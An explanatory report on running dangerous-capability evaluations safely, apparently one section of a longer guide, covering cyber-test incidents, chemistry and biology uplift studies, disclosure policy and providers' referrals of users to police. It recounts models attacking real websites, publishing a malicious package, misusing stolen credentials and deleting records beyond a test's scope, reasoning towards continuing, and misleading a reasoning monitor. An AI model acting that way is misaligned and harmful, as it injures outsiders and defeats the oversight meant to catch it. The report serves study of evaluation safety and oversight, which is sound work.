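Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, so a model attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. OpenAI describes the weakness the model exploited as basic. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and began repairs.

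Anthropic found four similar incidents in tests that one outside partner had built. Two of them did more visible damage. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

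A test connected to the internet by mistake can be more dangerous than one connected on purpose, because the evaluator has no reason to watch for outside harm and has told the model that everything it meets is simulated. Such mistakes are also hard to find later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026. After finding it in August, the company widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

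### Whether the models mistook real people for simulated ones

Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures for this reason, but later withdrew that interpretation. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

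The best evidence comes from replaying the incidents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the work Mythos 5 had done just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model resume. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

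After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked even in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

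An evaluator therefore can't make a test safe by checking that the model can state the rules. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews reasoning after the event and found it would have missed the malicious package incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation also misled the monitor. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

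Studying an attack through these replays is much safer than repeating it on the internet, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it showed too much awareness of being in one. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did well partly because it reasoned that someone might be testing its behaviour. As models improve, simulated tests may become less informative, which will tempt evaluators to add realism again.

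### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI promised three changes after the incident and had made them by October with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Evaluators must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Monitoring during the evaluation can flag or block out-of-scope actions. AISI has also reconsidered how it designs its tests, having promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

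OpenAI is building more isolated test machines and adding network controls, so that breaking into one service is not enough to reach the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to recognise a broken task and stop, instead of trying increasingly questionable ways to finish it.

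No single change would have prevented all three incidents. AISI could have avoided its own by limiting internet access, but OpenAI had already limited access and Irregular thought it had too. Irregular would have discovered its mistake if it had tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting the run. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the company didn't know about, so a check beforehand would probably have missed the flaws, and live monitoring had a better chance of stopping the agents early.

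Task design deserves as much attention as containment. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved produced 93% of the message board's discussion, and evaluators can easily remove an impossible task or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. Some tests must use problems with no known solution, because evaluators want to know whether a model can find one, and in those tests the option to stop matters more.

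UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right aim, but it may not be fully achievable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Evaluators should therefore assume the barriers might fail and keep someone on duty with the authority to stop the run.

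### Whether the tests caused the danger or revealed it

The people AISI's agents targeted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They faced the risk because evaluators had combined a hacking task, missing filters and a live connection, so on this reading the tests caused the hazard. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree.

AISI also argues that it exists to find such behaviour before more capable models spread, and good evidence supports this view too. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed that Mythos 5 would act so recklessly. OpenAI's agents had started misusing its systems during training, weeks before the ExploitGym run that led to the attack, so cancelling the evaluation would not have removed the underlying problem. Developers run many agents internally without all the safeguards that customers' models have.

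However, "before release" is only partly accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the models that harmed real systems were production models, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. The tests revealed dangers in existing models and also warned of dangers in future ones.

The facts fit poorly with a third suspicion, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The target of the largest attack discovered it first, and OpenAI delayed its own training runs in response.

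The two main readings are compatible because the tests exposed a real weakness in the models, but evaluators could have learned most of what they did without putting strangers at risk. A closed test would have recorded an agent's attempts to reach outsiders, and Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced similar attacks across 100 simulated scenarios. Blocking the connection would have lost some information, since it would have ended the manipulation of the maintainer before it developed, but that loss is small compared with malicious code reaching the users of a public project.

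Evaluators also lost time and trust because of the incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic's partner, and by November AISI was sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. Until that review appears, the detailed accounts of AISI's incident come from AISI, which ran the test, and the companies whose models it tested.

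### Chemistry and biology

The danger of a chemistry or biology test is that it may leave behind a list of poisons, a workable plan or a person with new skills. It is less likely than a cybersecurity test to lead to an attack on a stranger's computer.

An early example is the 2022 article *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. They worked with a small American company whose drug-design software normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic.

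The researchers made none of these substances. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and an attacker would still have to make the chemical and use it, so the number 40,000 overstates the danger. The exercise still showed that a tool for finding medicines could easily be used to find poisons. It had arguably shown this once the software rediscovered VX, which was already well known. Each new candidate after that added little to the argument and lengthened a list that someone had to protect or destroy. Evaluators can limit such hazards by deciding in advance what result would answer their question and stopping once they have it.

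Uplift studies measure danger more directly by comparing what people achieve with and without a model's help. In AISI's study of written virus-recovery plans, which CSIS cites, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet. The success rate rose by a smaller factor, which depends on the rate in the internet-only group. If 20% of that group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply about 54% in the group with a model. If only 5% had, it would imply about 20%.

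A written study is safer than laboratory work because nobody has to handle a virus. But each successful answer is a feasible plan for recovering a virus, and someone has to grade and store it. The study therefore produces more of these hazardous documents when the model performs better.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together approximate recovering a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

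So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done anything from slightly hindering participants to helping them substantially. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

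Stand-in tasks let researchers measure relevant skills without anyone making a dangerous virus. Some hazard remains, because a novice who learns to grow cells keeps the skill. Researchers can limit this by vetting participants, supervising the laboratory and keeping participants from seeing how the tasks would fit together in an attack. They should also end participants' access to any model with reduced safeguards when the study finishes. These precautions make the study less realistic, because a determined attacker would choose their own methods and could spend much longer on the work.

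### Guarding a model with weakened safeguards

A model with reduced safeguards is worth stealing because the thief doesn't have to defeat its full protections. How much the theft matters depends on how the evaluator weakened the safeguards.

In AISI's cyber tests, the companies' filters ran outside the models, and the institute had permission to switch them off. A thief who stole AISI's login could use the models without filters, but only until somebody noticed and cut off access. On the day it discovered its incident, the institute disabled internal access to its most capable models. A developer can also retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which creates a new set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies those weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't switch it off.

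Evaluators should therefore switch off filters, which they can later restore, wherever that is enough, and retrain a model only if its own refusals still prevent a useful measurement. Outside testers can usually work through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after the incidents at its partner, and now sets requirements for outside partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

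Stealing a model with weakened safeguards helps an attacker mainly if the model is more capable than open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone with enough skill can remove. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those in its incident. Theft of a frontier model with weakened safeguards is therefore most dangerous when the model is new, which is also when evaluators most need to test it and when the most people may be asking for access.

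## Deciding which results to publish, share or withhold

After a test, the evaluator has a score, many transcripts and perhaps a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Publishing everything could help an attacker, but readers couldn't check the conclusion if it were published alone. Most of the hard decisions are about individual details, such as a sample question or the model's name.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

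The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, participants' expertise, full results on public tests, the study's limitations |
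| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | A full description of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods, techniques for drawing out more of a model's ability |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes national security agencies | A working way to exploit a particular model, data used to train it for biology tests, private question sets |

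The tiers are precautionary, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard. Evaluators can still publish part of a sensitive item. For example, the Forum recommends that reports on question-based tests include one sample question, with details such as the name of a virus removed.

For some items, the right tier depends on what the evaluator found. The names of the models tested are normally public, but if one of them is easy to exploit, naming it could help attackers choose a target. The Forum's advice is less clear when that model is already on the market. In one passage, the Forum favours naming the model so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but in another it advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

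Delaying disclosure can resolve part of this conflict. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but badly for open-weight models, since no fix can reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why "it cannot" may need more detail than "it can"

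Some of the experts the Forum consulted want fuller disclosure when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer normally makes this claim to show that a model is safe to release, so outsiders have a strong reason to check it. The details should also be less hazardous to publish, because the transcripts show the model failing. If the model has the ability, the Forum accepts that a company might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

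Underestimating a model's abilities has different consequences from overestimating them. A model can do badly because the evaluator wrote poor prompts, left filters on or allowed too little time, all of which look like a lack of ability from outside. If nobody notices, the developer may release a dangerous model. A high score can also mislead, for instance if the model has memorised the answers, but that mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards.

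However, a failed test isn't always safe to publish in full. A list of the hardest steps in making a weapon is just as useful to a human reader if the model couldn't complete them, and a later model might succeed with the same prompts. The extra detail should therefore mostly cover how hard the evaluator tried: the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the safeguards in place.

### The STREAM standard

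Secrecy can hide dishonesty as well as honest mistakes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies in other industries have misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a company's own summary of its tests, though they don't show that AI developers also mislead the public.

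STREAM is a reporting standard for question-based tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. They ask developers to report:

- **Relevance:** the danger that the test measures, the scores that would count as evidence for or against it, and a sample question with an answer.
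- **Construction and marking:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how far markers agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing time.
- **Performance:** scores with a margin of error, and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how human experts did, or why the developer has no human scores.
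- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a company could score perfectly by describing a bad test well, though readers could then see that the test was bad.

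Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as AISI, and include that body's statement in the report. They can also black out parts of a sample question. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but say how many steps they removed and roughly how long the text was. A reader can then judge how demanding the question is without learning how to answer it.

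STREAM and the Forum's tiers differ most on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's full ability. The Forum puts these methods in the trusted-network tier and suggests publishing only broad facts, such as the number of hours spent, though it notes that many experts wanted the methods to be public. STREAM calls for a detailed public account, with a statement from an outside party covering anything too sensitive to publish.

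The outside statement seems the better compromise because readers learn that someone other than the developer has seen the missing details. Its value depends on whether that outsider is free to criticise the developer. AISI, for example, has no legal power to demand models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

### How companies' reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google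 DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

The companies could improve a lot by copying each other, since 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, at least partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Security might explain leaving out the first two, but it is hard to see how publishing the third would help an attacker.

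All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. Reed and colleagues did let the companies' safety teams challenge the scores, and they chose reports that were among the most detailed, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse at the time. They also think reporting has become more detailed over the years, so these scores may not describe current reports.

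### What thin reporting hides, and who gains

One of their examples shows how a missing explanation can hide a real change in ability. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model had to choose one right answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that an easier format might hide a difference between the models.

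Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. The expert scores were already public, so omitting them did not protect anyone.

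Developers gain most when they alone decide what counts as hazardous, because they can avoid awkward questions about a weak test and keep useful techniques from competitors. The Forum's tiers make this easier by allowing a company to restrict some information because it is either dangerous or commercially valuable. An outsider who sees only a gap in the report can't tell which reason applies. Companies could fix this with little effort by labelling every omission as security-related or commercial and having an outside body confirm the security claims.

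Independent reports are another check. SecureBio has published assessments separately from the developers whose models it tests, and plans to continue where this helps transparency. Its report on GPT-5.5 shows how much an evaluator can publish about a worrying result without telling anyone how to make a weapon. SecureBio gave the dates of its access (2 to 9 April 2026), said that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, and reported that the model beat every expert's score on its written tests. It called the results on longer practical tasks strong but less conclusive. SecureBio had only eight days with the model, which limited its assessment.

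### A managed release: AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2025 *Science* published a paper by Wittmann and colleagues on how well this screening works on proteins designed by AI. The study had found a weakness, so publishing the full methods could have helped someone exploit it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers borrowed a practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. They began in late 2023 and spent 10 months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop fixes. They published only after those fixes were in wide use.

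After the fixes, the researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, and others wanted restraint. The researchers published the paper but gave control of the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

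Scientists who want this material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause.

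The scheme also provides for material to be released once the risk has fallen, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running. These arrangements matter because a hazardous file can easily still exist after the project has ended and the people who made it have lost interest.

This is a better model than letting a company answer each request itself, since the committee has no product to protect. Someone still has to judge who is "legitimate", which could disadvantage a capable researcher without a well-known employer. Confidentiality may also limit public criticism, because a scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted data might not be free to explain it. The approach worked partly because the flaw could be fixed, and delaying publication of a dangerous fact that has no fix only postpones the problem.

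### Restricting biological training data

The same choice comes up earlier, with the data that biological AI models learn from. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of data on pathogens. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels in detail:

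| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of each use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts or escape detection | Verified identity |
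| 3 | How easily viruses likely to infect humans spread, how severe they are and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would bring their software to a secure computer that holds the data and could take away only results that had passed a check. English health researchers already analyse patient records in this way.

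The proposal depends on models needing such data to gain dangerous abilities, and some evidence supports this. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Evo 2 improved again when researchers trained it further on data from viruses that infect humans. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering can weaken selected abilities in protein models, but that further training may restore them. Leaving data out therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

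The rules would cover only new data, however. The viral sequences that restored Evo 2's abilities already existed, so the rules wouldn't have prevented that experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models can predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. The framework assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences, so its levels will need revising if models can learn enough from sequences.

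Support for the proposal is narrower than some coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed a general call for data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Four of them co-wrote the *Science* paper, which expands on that call.

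Advocates of open science object that restrictions may slow work that saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January, and vaccine makers used early data to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus entered human cells might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

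Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how large the COVID-19 outbreak would become. A panel would have had to decide before it had the evidence, and perhaps before it had ever met. Governments could avoid the delay by having the exemption start automatically when doctors confirm a cluster of human cases and end only when the panel votes to end it. The drawback is that this would release some sensitive data about outbreaks that stay small.

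Scientists also worry that rules meant to be narrow will end up too broad. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that a draft US policy on human research data treated all types of data alike, whatever the privacy risk, and asked for tiers instead. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls on such experiments but thinks officials could apply the new rules too loosely or too tightly.

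Bloomfield and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent board that writes specific rules. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to answer requests for genetic data and some scientists have found the decisions arbitrary. Evaluators who restrict their results should offer the same protections, since an unanswered request leaves a researcher in much the same position as a refusal.

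### A decision procedure for one report

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt with a cash prize, and wants to know whether a chatbot could help visitors cheat. An evaluator asks the chatbot 40 questions about the clues, and it answers 30 correctly. Regular visitors average 18. The evaluator also finds a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal where the prize is. The evaluator could decide what to publish as follows:

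1. **Divide the report into separate items.** These are the scores, the method, a sample question, the full set of questions and the prompt.
2. **Ask what each item would let someone do that they couldn't do already.** The scores tell a cheat only that chatbots can help, which most visitors would guess. The prompt leads straight to the prize.
3. **Publish anything that gives no significant help, even if it is embarrassing.** The evaluator tried each question only once. This makes the test look weak but doesn't help anyone cheat, so it belongs in the public report.
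4. **Try removing details before withholding a whole item.** The sample question is safe to publish without the name of the room it refers to.
5. **Give the rest to the fewest people who can fix or check it.** The museum and the chatbot's supplier get the prompt. An outside reviewer reads all 40 questions and says publicly whether they are a fair test.
6. **Set a date for releasing what remains.** The evaluator can publish the prompt once the supplier has fixed the fault, and the questions once somebody has won the prize.

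If the chatbot had answered only 10 questions correctly, the museum might want to announce that chatbots can't help people cheat. The evaluator should then publish more about the method, including the instructions given to the chatbot, the time allowed and whether any filter was on. If readers learned that a filter was on and that the chatbot had one attempt at each question, they could see that the announcement was premature.

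## Screening conversations, storing them and reporting users

Once a model is on the market, some real users will make dangerous requests, so overseers no longer have to invent them. The provider can look for those users in the conversations that already pass through its computers. When it finds one, it has to decide whether to end the chat, close the account or call the police. People may die if it does too little, but calling the police may send armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting.

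### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known material.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or ask for a closer look.
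3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. In a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff carry out a deeper investigation and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
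5. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a date to meet the last test. OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria, so they are harder to evade, but outsiders can't judge whether they are sensible.

OpenAI has since added milder responses. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. If the software is wrong, these measures do much less damage than a police visit. When OpenAI's staff see signs that a teenager is in acute distress, they may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, but they don't share the conversation.

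Anthropic has published less about its steps. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) explains that a Safeguards Team designs the monitoring and that the company can warn, suspend or ban users. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report that gives more detail. According to investigators, Anthropic's software scans for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and severe cases go to a human team that can contact the police.

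Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". As written, this is broader than OpenAI's test because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy describes what Anthropic is allowed to do, and its reviewers may apply a much stricter standard.

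### Bans, appeals and referrals in numbers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they can't show how many people discussed violence.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received about 35,000 appeals against bans and reversed about 1,000 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. Between January and June 2026, it received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6%. The rise might mean that Anthropic's systems made more mistakes, or that its staff became better at correcting them.

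Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026, so the number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000. Someone who loses an account by mistake may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. An appeal also does little for someone the company has already reported, because the police will still know what they have read.

Much less data is available on police referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI disclosed a total of over 200 for July to September but did not say which countries were involved, how many cases led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Anthropic's transparency page has no count of referrals for violence.

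Both companies give exact totals for reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and separates images that match known material from new images found by a classifier. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the same period. US law requires companies to report this material when they learn of it but leaves most referrals for violence to their discretion, though they could count those referrals just as carefully.

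OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals police found groundless, because total referrals can rise when a company catches more attackers or when it reports more harmless people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

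On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured.

OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says her messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. They decided to ban the account but not report it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning the company then required for a report.

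Despite the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. If a company bans a user without making a referral, it can lose track of them, and nobody else knows there was a concern.

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users before the shooting. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted experts and made the criteria more flexible "several months ago". Under the newer criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account banned in June. After the attack, it promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

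The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter criteria. Such a review might have led someone to look at this account again before February. But it would require OpenAI to keep banned users' conversations for months, including those of people who were never dangerous.

Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months to interview her or look for weapons, but they might have found no grounds to act. When BetaKit reported on the case in February, OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the Canadian government or the public, so outsiders couldn't judge how clear the warning was. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's high standard for reporting sounded reasonable, though in hindsight a report would have been good.

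### Arrests that followed referrals

Anthropic made the opposite decision about a 30-year-old woman in Florida. According to the arrest report quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), she told Claude on 26 September that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers contacted the police, and deputies arrested her at home without incident.

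Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, which *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as a second-degree felony. Dellinger gives the maximum penalty as 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". The court gave her a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

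It is unclear from the early October reports whether she intended to attack anyone. If she did, Anthropic may have saved lives. If she was venting to something she thought of as a diary, the referral exposed her to a possible prison sentence for a private outburst. A conviction wouldn't show whether she intended an attack, because the charge concerns the threat and not a plan to carry it out. Arrests and convictions are therefore a poor measure of how many attacks monitoring prevents.

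Her case was at least the third of its kind to reach police since August, according to Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026). Another Florida case is a stronger argument for referral, because the police had a known target to protect and a deadline. Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and that his plan included places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes it as plausible that the report prevented harm.

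A case in Brazil is harder to assess. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that police in Espírito Santo state arrested a 36-year-old man whom they accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo adds that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

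He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked evidence that could matter a great deal, because a question about poison reads differently if the chatbot has just suggested a detective story plot. Companies should include both sides of the relevant exchange in a referral, even though this discloses more text. OpenAI cites the Brazilian case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots, but the accusation is still in dispute.

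### Why most flags point to harmless people

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate filter mostly flags other people. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. The filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

true flags = 100 × 90% = 90

false flags = 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a planner, although the filter is right about 99.9% of harmless users.

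Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they forward 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. The company now reports 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless people to the police, so about one report in 13 concerns a real planner. The other 19 planners go unreported because the filter misses ten and the reviewers dismiss nine.

Human review spares 99,000 harmless people from a police report, but it means a stranger reads the private conversations of all 100,000. At ten minutes each, the reading would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people.

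After a missed attack, a company will come under pressure to lower its threshold. It can loosen the filter, so that it catches 95% of planners but flags 0.5% of harmless users. It can also tell reviewers to report more doubtful cases, so that they pass on 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones. The table shows the results, rounded to whole people:

| Setting | Conversations to review | Planners reported | Harmless people reported |
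|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 100,000 | 81 | 1,000 |
| Looser filter only | 500,000 | 86 | 5,000 |
| Looser review only | 100,000 | 86 | 5,000 |
| Both looser | 500,000 | 90 | 25,000 |

Loosening either stage catches about five more planners and reports 4,000 more harmless people, or nearly 900 for each extra planner. Loosening the filter also gives reviewers five times as much to read. Unless the company hires more, they will have to hurry, and their error rate will probably rise.

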